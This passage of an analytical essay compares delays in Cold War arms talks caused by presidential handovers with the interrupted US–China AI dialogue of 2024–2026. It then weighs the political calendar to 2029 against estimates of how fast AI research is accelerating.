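- **A longer ordinary recess.** SALT I once paused for nearly four months between rounds. Allowing four months instead of two would lower the attributed count by up to four months, mostly in the 1977 and 1989 rows.
- **An earlier start in 1976.** Kissinger last met Brezhnev in Moscow on 22 January, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Kissinger Moscow Trip* (1976). Counting from that day would add just over a month at the same share.
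- **The months after SALT II.** The table charges nothing for the nineteen months between the treaty's signature and Reagan's inauguration, because the invasion of Afghanistan stopped the process. But Miller notes that in 1979 even senators who favoured the treaty were glad to avoid a vote once public opposition became clear. Charging a quarter of those months to electoral caution would add about five.

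Miller's rule of thumb of a year lost per handover is about right for the whole interruption and somewhat high for the part that the new president caused. When he wrote in 1984, he could draw on the cases of 1969, 1977 and 1981. In the table, these average 11.7 months in total and 8.8 months after applying the shares attributed to the new president. Including 1989 lowers the attributed average to 7.8 months.

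Miller also suggested that, with election years added, as many as two years in every four might be bad for arms control. The record doesn't support that as an average. Only two of the five presidential elections from 1972 to 1988, those in 1976 and 1984, clearly delayed the talks. The 1972 election helped, because Nixon wanted SALT I to strengthen his image as a peacemaker.

### Does a lost month delay a treaty by a month?

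The total of 41.7 months counts calendar time, but delegations spent much of their time at home even when the talks were going well. The first seven INF rounds after March 1985 took up 355 of 744 days, slightly less than half. At that rate, Bush's five-month delay eliminated about one full round and part of another, and the 41.7 months would have contained about 20 months of formal sessions.

More sessions would not necessarily have brought a treaty sooner. When the first round under Bush ended in August 1989, Nazarkin regretted that it had solved no major issue, while Burt reported "good, solid progress", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989). More progress came in September, when the foreign ministers met in Wyoming. The Soviet Union stopped making START depend on an agreement about missile defence, and the United States withdrew its proposal to ban mobile missiles, provided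 that Congress paid for American ones. In May 1990 the ministers settled how to count cruise missiles on bombers and decided to limit those on ships and submarines in a separate agreement, according to FAS's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) Chronology*. Governments had to make these decisions, and Bush's administration first had to work out what it wanted. An earlier first round would have helped only if it had forced that work to start sooner.

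When the START talks ended also depended on outside events. After the Gulf War of early 1991, with the Soviet economy in steep decline, Bush told his advisers to "sprint" for a treaty before a summer summit in Moscow, according to the Office of the Historian. Starting five months earlier in 1989 might have left fewer disputes to settle in 1991, but it is hard to show that the treaty would have been signed five months sooner.

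Reagan's pause is the largest entry in the table, at a third of the attributed total, but it may have barely delayed the START treaty. If the talks had opened in January 1981, Brezhnev would still have refused the cuts Reagan wanted, and agreement would have had to wait for Gorbachev. The ten-month delay in Nixon's first year probably made little difference to SALT I either, because its main obstacle, the link between limits on missiles and limits on defences, needed decisions that the two leaders did not make until 1971.

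Ford's hold on SALT II lasted ten months, but Miller thinks it contributed to a delay of several years. By 1976 Kissinger was insisting that the treaty was 95 per cent finished, according to Time. The talks had taken 38 months to reach the beginning of that year, and finishing it took another 41. Because the treaty was still unfinished, Carter could change its terms in 1977 and the Soviet Union's coded missile test could hold it up in 1978.

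As a rough illustration, suppose that the lost months attributed to Nixon and Reagan delayed no treaty, that each month attributed to Ford and Carter delayed SALT II by two months, and that each remaining month delayed a treaty by one month. The total delay to treaties would be 34 months, not far below the 42 months of lost time. But these multipliers are guesses, and the delays belong to different treaties. About 25 of the 34 months fall on SALT II and do not carry over to START, which began from different terms. The calculation is therefore no reason to think that Bush and Gorbachev could have signed START in early 1988 instead of July 1991.

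The delay in 1976 and 1977 probably did the most damage, although Reagan's pause was longer. A SALT II treaty signed by the end of 1976 would have reached the Senate three years, rather than six months, before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

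## US–China AI talks across a change of president, 2024–2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Their next formal session was in New York on 20 September 2026, after Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden. The four kinds of date used for the arms talks also apply to this interruption.

| | US–China AI talks |
|---|---|
| Last formal session | 14 May 2024 |
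| Change of leader | 20 January 2025 |
| Next formal session | 20 September 2026 |
| Return to the earlier terms | 19 November 2026 by the American account; China has not confirmed it |
| Gap in talks | 20 months |
| Time between the two sessions | 28 months |

The gap is nearly three months longer than the one before the START talks began under Reagan. But there was much less to interrupt in 2025, because the two governments had met for one day, written no draft and set no date for another session.

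### One session under Biden

At their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold the Geneva talks, which their officials took six months to arrange. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, both technology specialists, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, a diplomat who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, led the Chinese one. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry, above all export controls on advanced chips. The Chinese also argued that the United Nations should lead in governing the technology. The two sides announced no agreement.

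A second round never took place. When the foreign minister, Wang Yi, received Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in Beijing in August 2024, the Chinese account of the meeting listed another round of AI talks, at a suitable time, among the next steps. Several things may have prevented it. The American campaign was under way, and the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's main order on AI, so Beijing could expect a Trump administration to want something different. Beijing had also suspended its nuclear arms control talks with Washington in July over American arms sales to Taiwan. On 2 December the Biden administration tightened the chip controls again and added about 140 entities to its trade blacklist, after which there was little chance of a session before the inauguration.

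Biden and Xi still reached one agreement when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the election. Both governments published a commitment to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The United States had already promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for its own nuclear decisions, so only Xi's commitment was new. The two leaders also reviewed their work on AI risks since Woodside, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Like the elder Bush with START II, Biden used the weeks after an election to conclude an agreement with a foreign leader. Biden's was far easier to conclude because it was one sentence with no inspections and needed no Senate vote.

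### The reversals of 2025

Within hours of taking office, Trump repealed Biden's October 2023 AI order, which had required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. Three days later he asked for an AI action plan within 180 days, and the White House published it on 23 July 2025, one day late. Nixon and the elder Bush had ordered similar policy reviews, which took about as long but ended with a delegation flying out to meet the Soviet side. Trump's plan called for countering Chinese influence in international AI governance bodies, and the next session with China was still fourteen months away.

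The effect of the change of president showed first abroad, at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States refused. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. Britain did not sign either, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The United States, Britain and China had all signed the declaration of the first such summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023.

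The British and American governments then renamed their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Britain's became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. Ministers said it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and not on bias or free speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department, which runs it, also gave it the job of assessing foreign adversaries' AI systems.

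The British changes are harder to attribute to turnover in Britain. Labour replaced the Conservatives, who had founded the institute, in July 2024, but kept its name for seven months and changed it 25 days after Trump's inauguration. The timing suggests that Britain was adjusting to the new US administration, though ministers gave other reasons and the government may have had more than one motive.

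Much survived the change of president. Both institutes kept testing models, and the August 2024 agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic gave the American one access to their systems stayed in place. Federal agencies kept the chief AI officers whom Biden had made them appoint. The annual defence act that Biden signed in December 2024 stated as policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, and a new president could not repeal that statement by himself. Scientists from China and the West kept meeting unofficially, including in Shanghai in July 2025. China also gained a rough counterpart to the two institutes in February 2025, when a group of its universities and research bodies formed the China AI Safety and Development Association.

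### Seven rounds of trade talks without AI

The trade war is the most obvious rival explanation for the gap. In April 2025 the American tariff on Chinese goods reached 145 per cent and the Chinese tariff on American goods 125 per cent, and the two governments were not going to discuss the safety of AI models that month. But they began trade talks on 10 May 2025, again in Geneva, and held further rounds in London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur by the end of October. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks.

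In September 2026 the same two men discussed AI in the eighth round. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two sides had a working channel for more than sixteen months, and used it seven times, before they put AI on the agenda. The tariff fight can explain at most the first four months of that gap. Because Trump imposed the tariffs, those months still count as delay from the change of president, like the delay from Nixon's linkage in 1969.

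Chip controls don't explain the gap well either. They were a standing Chinese complaint in 2024, and Washington kept them out of the September 2026 discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent, but Trump and Xi met as planned three days later.

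Beijing seems to have been willing to talk for at least part of this period. When Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, China's account of the meeting listed AI among the subjects on which the two countries could cooperate. But in July 2025 Beijing had also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which it wanted to base in Shanghai. China might have accepted talks with the United States earlier, but there is no sign that it pressed hard for them, as Moscow had with Bush in 1989.

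Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. He and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, China's foreign ministry spokesman announced (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Fudan University (2026) saw the visit as a move towards a "more pragmatic framework" for discussing AI. The American specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure how much the new channels would achieve. Analysts at CSIS, a Washington research institute, thought Xi's wider aim was to prolong the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls (*Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, 2026). If so, the AI talks may have been partly a way for Beijing to keep relations calm.

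Officials took four months to get from the May agreement to a session. The same step took six months under Biden, so the delay was not unusual.

### How much of the gap to charge to the new president

The delegations had already been home for eight months when Trump took office, so none of the 20 months can be discounted as a normal recess between rounds. The question is how much of that time the two governments would have saved if Trump had lost.

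Biden's record is the best guide to how soon Kamala Harris would have held a second round if she had won. His administration failed to arrange one in the eight months after Geneva. If Harris had also taken eight months, the second session would have come in late September 2025, and the change of president would account for about 12 of the 20 months. If she had met the Chinese as soon as she took office, it would account for all 20. It might also account for none of them, because a Harris administration might have tightened the chip controls several times and never held a second round.

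Trump was president at both ends of those 20 months, so the gap ended because he changed his own policy rather than because the leader changed. By 2026 there was more to worry about, and Bessent has spoken of dangerous Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials thought safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into Chinese advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument would have appealed to a president of either party, which suggests that part of the gap reflects how long American officials in general took to see a use for the talks.

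The talks probably lost about a year to turnover. This estimate is less certain than any of those for the Cold War cases except 1983–85, mainly because a single day of talks gives little idea of what the normal pace would have been.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

The New York session was part of the trade talks on 20 September. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, joined He and Bessent. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered AI in one sentence, at the end of its report on trade. Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. By the next day, Beijing had not said whether it would accept.

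Several accounts, including Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), called the New York talks the first AI dialogue between the two countries. They were the first only under the trade mechanism, as China's commerce ministry specified. The mistake is understandable, since little connected them with the 2024 talks in Geneva. Diplomats and technology officials ran the Geneva talks, while a treasury secretary and a vice-premier led those in New York, as CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* also reported. Bessent and He can speak for their presidents in a way that Chhabra and Yang could not, but they also have tariffs and soybeans to settle, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the AI talks could lose their venue.

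Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), he urged safeguards on AI at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. The two governments nonetheless announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology and a channel for incidents. The announcements differed in ways that are easy to miss:

- **The name.** The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The English text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) has "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".
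- **The date.** In the Chinese text the next exchange "will occur in November 2026". In the American one it would take place by November.
- **The purpose.** Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, asked on 28 September whether the bilateral talks were a sufficient framework, answered that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

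The disagreement over purpose, which the delegations already had in Geneva, is the one that could cause trouble. The change of president sharpened it. Under Biden, the United States had at least co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on AI at the UN in July 2024, after China co-sponsored an American one in March.

### Has the Dialogue met, and does the channel work?

In a speech in New York on 10 November 2026, Bessent said he expected the two sides in the Dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the Dialogue (Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

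Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November, during the APEC summit. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for more communication and coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention a session of the Dialogue, and neither did Bessent when he listed the trip's achievements the next day.

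Neither government appears to have announced a formal session by early December, which is some evidence that none took place. On the day of the summit, China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting, a video call about tariffs, six days earlier (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The ministry would probably have publicised an AI meeting too. Officials may still have met quietly, and either government could claim that the leaders' own exchange in Shenzhen fulfilled the September texts, which promised only an "exchange".

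If New York counts as the first session and nothing followed in November, the second is days late. That means very little, since recesses in the INF talks lasted up to 84 days and 20 September to 5 December is 76 days. But a missed date matters more in the US–China talks because they have no delegation that stays in place between sessions.

The incident channel is at an earlier stage, and there is no public evidence that it works yet. The two governments agreed in September to establish it, and on 10 November Bessent was still describing it as something they had agreed to establish. They have not defined an incident or said what notice each would owe the other. As of 17 November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

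Some commentators have compared the AI channel to the Cold War hotline, but it is much less developed. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline memorandum on 20 June 1963, an annex specified the cable route, the backup radio link and the teleprinters. The line was working ten weeks later, on 30 August. Ten weeks after Xi's visit to Washington, the AI channel had no published design or named staff.

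A channel can also fail because the other side does not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister would not take a call from his American counterpart. Bessent's version might avoid this problem, because he wants each side to warn the other about incidents involving its own models, and a warning does not require a reply. But a government can warn only about incidents it knows of, and the order that Trump repealed in January 2025 was the main federal rule obliging American developers to tell the government about their most powerful models. The order did not require them to report incidents, but its repeal removed one way for Washington to learn of a problem before a company chose to disclose it.

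### From nuclear weapons to "military decisions"

Bessent said in a CNBC interview on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. This is the most concrete result of Shenzhen, and it would be the first commitment on military AI between US and Chinese leaders since Lima.

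| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | the use of nuclear weapons | military decisions, or "major" ones |
| Role of humans | control | involvement |
| Who announced it | both governments | the American treasury secretary |
| Means of checking | none | none announced |

Bessent described the agreement in three ways in the same interview. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A drone that picks its own target would break the agreement under the first wording, but under the other two it might not, and neither might an automatic missile defence system. American and Chinese officers would have to agree on what counts as "major" before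 either side could say what it had promised.

The wording on the human role is also looser than in the 2024 Lima statement, which called for human "control" over the decision to launch nuclear weapons. An officer who has a few seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by an AI system is involved in the decision, but he probably does not control it.

Taken at face value, the Shenzhen agreement covers far more than the Lima statement but requires less in each case. A nuclear strike is a major military operation by any definition, so an agreement on those terms would also reaffirm most of what Biden and Xi said in Lima. Neither government had publicly withdrawn the Lima statement. It seems to have stayed in place through the 20 months without talks, as New START did between 2017 and 2021, because keeping either one required no new decision from Trump.

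Only the American side has described the new agreement. The Chinese account of Shenzhen includes AI remaining under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's version, but it doesn't mention weapons or military operations. Beijing included the nuclear commitment in its own account in 2024 and could easily have included the new commitment this time. Until it does, the safest reading is that the Lima statement still stands and that Bessent has reported a possible extension of it.

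The extension could be written into the memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries agreed in September to conclude as soon as possible, or put in writing at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again. At Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem".

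## The political calendar ahead and the time AI may allow

Trump's assurance to Xi in Shenzhen will last no longer than his presidency, which must end by 20 January 2029 because he cannot run again. The AI talks depend heavily on him. Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the relationship between the two presidents now defined relations between their countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

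### Dates that could interrupt the talks

| Date | Event | Months after 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2027 | Democrats take control of both houses of Congress | 1 |
| 10 January 2027 | The US–China trade truce runs out | 1 |
| Autumn 2027 (expected) | Chinese Communist Party congress | about 10 |
| March 2028 | China's legislature appoints a new government, during the American primaries | 15 |
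| 7 November 2028 | American presidential election | 23 |
| 20 January 2029 | Inauguration | 25 |

The party congress will probably delay diplomacy by weeks. The 2017 congress ended on 24 October, and Trump was in Beijing on 8 November. The 2022 congress ended on 22 October, and Xi met Biden in Bali on 14 November. A change of negotiator could matter more. He Lifeng, who leads the Chinese side, was born in 1955. Under the party's usual retirement age of 68, he would leave the Politburo at the congress and the government the following March. The party makes exceptions, as it did for the foreign minister, Wang Yi, in 2022.

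The date of China's next leadership change is unknown. Xi will be 74 at the congress, has no evident heir, and seems likely to take a fourth term as General Secretary. Rumours about his health are not evidence, and a probability of succession based on his age alone would not show how a successor would treat the AI talks. The Soviet precedent is mildly reassuring, because the deaths of three leaders in 1982–85 added no months to the count of lost time. But Gromyko ran foreign policy through all three, and Xi controls more decisions himself than Chernenko ever did. The calendar should include the risk of a succession without estimating how many months would be lost.

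### What the midterms changed

The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 did not disrupt the talks. Xi visited Washington six weeks before the vote, and Trump met him in Shenzhen sixteen days after it. The Democratic victory is likely to affect US AI law more than the talks.

Republicans in the outgoing Congress declined to pass laws restricting AI, and Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills from January, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The morning after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought the party might have 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. With 56 senators, it would need only four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. He expects a bill in the first months of 2027 with tough safety standards, mandatory testing and government approval for the most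 powerful models. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative who co-wrote a milder bill with a Republican, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that her party cannot wait until 2028.

Trump would still have to sign, since even on Hashim's numbers, overriding a veto would take eleven Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks Trump might sign something he would have refused a year ago. Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, worries more about Congress. In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures* (Haven, 2026), she writes that members of both parties have tended to cave to the industry's money and to its warnings about the economy and national security.

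A law would matter to the talks with China because the next president could not revoke it with a signature, the way Trump revoked Biden's executive order. If the law required developers to report serious incidents, Washington would also know about more of the events it is meant to report through the new US–China channel.

The new majority can also demand documents and block nominees, as Franzen (2026) notes in *What the Democratic 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. If the Senate stays Democratic and a Republican wins the presidency in 2028, confirming new negotiators could take longer than it did in 1989.

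### Twenty-five months, or fifteen

The January 2029 inauguration is about 25 months after early December 2026. If the talks stall in March 2028, as SALT II did in March 1976, the two governments will have 15 months to agree on anything difficult.

The new president then needs time to restart talks. If the gap is as short as the elder Bush's in 1989, talks would restart in June 2029, after a 15-month stall. If it is as long as Reagan's before START, they would restart in June 2030, after a 27-month stall. If it matches the last gap in the AI talks, which lasted 20 months from Trump's inauguration, they would restart in September 2030.

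This example is pessimistic, because Ford was fighting for his party's nomination in 1976 and Trump will not be on the ballot. A closer parallel is 1988, when Reagan was leaving, his vice president was running to succeed him, and the START delegations worked until after the vote without finishing. Vice President JD Vance heads the list of likely candidates in Stokel-Walker (2026), *Where the candidates stand on AI*. He believes restrictions on American companies could give Beijing an advantage, and he said AI executives' calls for oversight felt like a "Trojan horse". Trump might hesitate to make a deal with China that contained such restrictions, because Vance would have to defend it.

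The campaign may also give more attention to AI than any campaign gave to missile ceilings. In *2028* (Lehane, 2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls AI the "number-one issue" of that year, though his company has an interest in the subject. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hashim thinks AI decided few contests outside local races and ballot measures. Even a prominent issue need not stop a deal, since a candidate could also campaign on having made one.

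The Cold War averages imply a loss of about ten months around January 2029, compared with 15 to 27 months in the worked example. Delays before the vote averaged about two months across the five elections from 1972 to 1988, and each new president then added an average of 7.8 months.

### How fast is AI moving?

Ten months matter more if the technology changes a great deal in that time. Two assessments from 2026 suggest very different answers.

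METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October. It studied performance data on released and unreleased models, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, according to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

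The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Congress may be able to check it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wants Congress to read the unredacted report and endorses a proposal to subpoena the company (Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). From January, Democrats will hold the committee chairs and the subpoena power that comes with them (Bracy (2026), *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*).

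In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates how much researchers' effective labour would have to rise to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. If training runs grow no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, and she allows a range of two to three times. Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, effective labour must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so she settles on about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If faster researchers build better models, which speed up the researchers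 again, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

The word "naive" is hers, and the equal weighting matters a lot. If experiments depend more on computing power than on labour, further gains in labour will bring diminishing returns and the loop will slow. A shortage of computing power might not show up in data from 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel points to a much later date. In April and May 2026 it asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) about artificial general intelligence, defined as a system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists.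 Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The two assessments contradict each other less than their dates suggest. METR measured one company's present speed on tasks with clear answers. Six months before METR published, the panel forecast a milestone that covers every office job in the economy.

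The panel seems to have underestimated the pace of AI progress on shorter-term questions. METR also measures the longest software task, in hours of human expert work, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. The panel's median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between 3 and 4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

Governments would also have something to negotiate about once an AI system could find weaknesses in computer networks or do most of the research on its successor, even if it couldn't do every office job. Those abilities seem likely to arrive well before the panel's milestone, so the METR evidence deserves more weight in planning the talks, even at the lower end of its range.

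### When a reset would do the most damage

The table converts each length of delay into months of progress at Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025. It assumes that this pace stays constant throughout each delay, but progress will probably speed up or slow down.

| Speed relative to 2024–25 | 10-month delay | 15-month delay | 27-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 11 | 17 | 30 |
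| 1.4 times | 14 | 21 | 38 |
| 2 times | 20 | 30 | 54 |
| 2.9 times | 29 | 44 | 78 |

At METR's central estimate, AI would advance as much during even an average Cold War delay as it did in 20 months at the earlier pace. During a delay as long as Reagan's, after a stalled campaign year, it would advance as much as in four and a half years at that pace.

Faster AI progress could make the 2029 handover matter less. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic's models lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to automating it by the end of that year. If that is right, the most important decisions will fall to Trump and Xi whatever happens in the 2028 campaign. A missed session in 2027 would then do more harm than a long pause in 2029, because it would use up some of the little time left before those decisions. The interruptions to worry about would be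 a collapse of the trade truce and the weeks around the party congress.

If the panel is right, a reset matters much less. If AI talks lost 15 per cent of the 24 years between now and 2050, the share that arms talks lost on the attributed count, they would lose about three and a half years and have more than twenty left. But the panel's figures also allow for an earlier arrival. The median expert put a quarter of the probability before 2039, which, combined with the 80 per cent, gives roughly one chance in five.

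The handover would do the most damage if AI begins to do most AI research at some point from 2028 to 2030. The two governments would then be out of contact, or meeting without instructions, in the months when a limit was easiest to agree. A test ban could have stopped MIRVs only before testing was complete. A limit on automated research might have a similar deadline, because a company that has already used its models to build a better one cannot undo the advance. This case would occur if the date Todd extrapolates is only a year or two too early.

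### Are AI talks less exposed than arms talks?

Governments owned the missiles, so when Washington had no position, nobody else in the United States could negotiate about them. But private companies build the advanced AI models, and they will have much the same engineers and testing methods on 21 January 2029 as on the 19th. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could get in the way. Specialists could continue such exchanges during a policy review.

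Agreements on AI can also be small enough to need no Senate vote, as the Lima statement was, but a new president can abandon them without a vote. The nuclear agreements that survived presidents who opposed them had other protections. New START was a ratified treaty, and satellites let Reagan check Soviet compliance with SALT II. Neither side has a comparable way to see which AI models the other is training or how it tests them.

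The terms of an AI agreement also go out of date. A ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers meant the same thing in 1979 as it had in 1974. A list of dangerous abilities to test for, written for the models of 2027, might miss the ones that matter in 2029. Two governments that returned to their earlier terms after a long gap would recover very little. In this respect AI talks are more vulnerable to delay than arms talks were, and I think this disadvantage outweighs the advantage of being able to sign without the Senate.

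Companies are an uncertain source of continuity too, because they adjust to whoever governs. Hashim expects them to soften their opposition to regulation as they prepare for a Democratic president, and Haven describes an industry "frantically pivoting" towards the newly empowered party.

### The White House accord as a test

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump published on 29 September 2026, will show how durable voluntary promises are. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. The commitments cover internal controls, internal and external audits, and board supervision. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "police yourselves", along with pressing ahead and projecting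 optimism.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. Each company has agreed to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards, and it will aim to convene an independent committee of its board to review compliance. These commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

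A company could therefore drop the accord without breaking a law, and the next president could stop asking about it. The administration has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), and a Democratic Congress might do that without waiting for a White House draft.

The voluntary agreements of August 2024 on access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are an encouraging precedent because they lasted through the change from Biden to Trump. Both companies already had people doing the work, and stopping would have been a visible decision. By the same reasoning, auditors under contract and a board committee that meets regularly are more likely to last until 2029 than a pledge that nobody has started to carry out.

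The accord binds no Chinese company, and Beijing is not a party to it, but it can help the talks indirectly. Bessent wants to exchange testing methods with China, and he will have more to offer if American companies have settled on some.

### What the next president would inherit

Handovers in the arms talks were quickest when new leaders kept the inherited terms, kept the officials who knew those terms, faced a deadline they could easily meet, or found the other side already offering something acceptable. The AI talks currently have one of these advantages and parts of two others.

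Of the conditions that could help a new president move quickly, a willing counterpart is the strongest. If Xi is still in office in January 2029, the new president will face a leader who has discussed AI with both Biden and Trump. After the May summit, China's foreign minister asked both sides to "maintain policy continuity and stability" (quoted in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, Harding, 2026). But Xi wants safeguards, and Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). A successor more comfortable with regulation could move towards Beijing, as Biden moved towards Putin's offer on New START, and the change of president would then save time. A successor who shared Vance's suspicions probably would not make that move.

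A new president would inherit few terms on AI beyond the Lima sentence, because the two governments have not published matching accounts of what they agreed in 2026. There is nothing yet that a president could simply agree to, as Biden agreed to extend New START in his first two weeks.

The officials are likely to change on both sides. Bessent is a political appointee, and He Lifeng is near retirement age. In Washington, career staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation are the most likely to provide continuity, since their institute survived the last change of administration under a new name. However, they do not lead the talks.

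No AI agreement has an expiry date that would force an early decision in 2029. The nearest deadline is in trade. According to Harding, China has promised to buy at least 17 billion dollars of American farm goods a year through 2028, so that commitment ends three weeks before the inauguration. A new president who wanted to renew it would have to talk to Beijing early, probably through the same trade channel now used for the AI talks. That could put AI on the agenda, or AI could wait behind trade issues such as soybeans, as it did for seven rounds of talks in 2025 and 2026.
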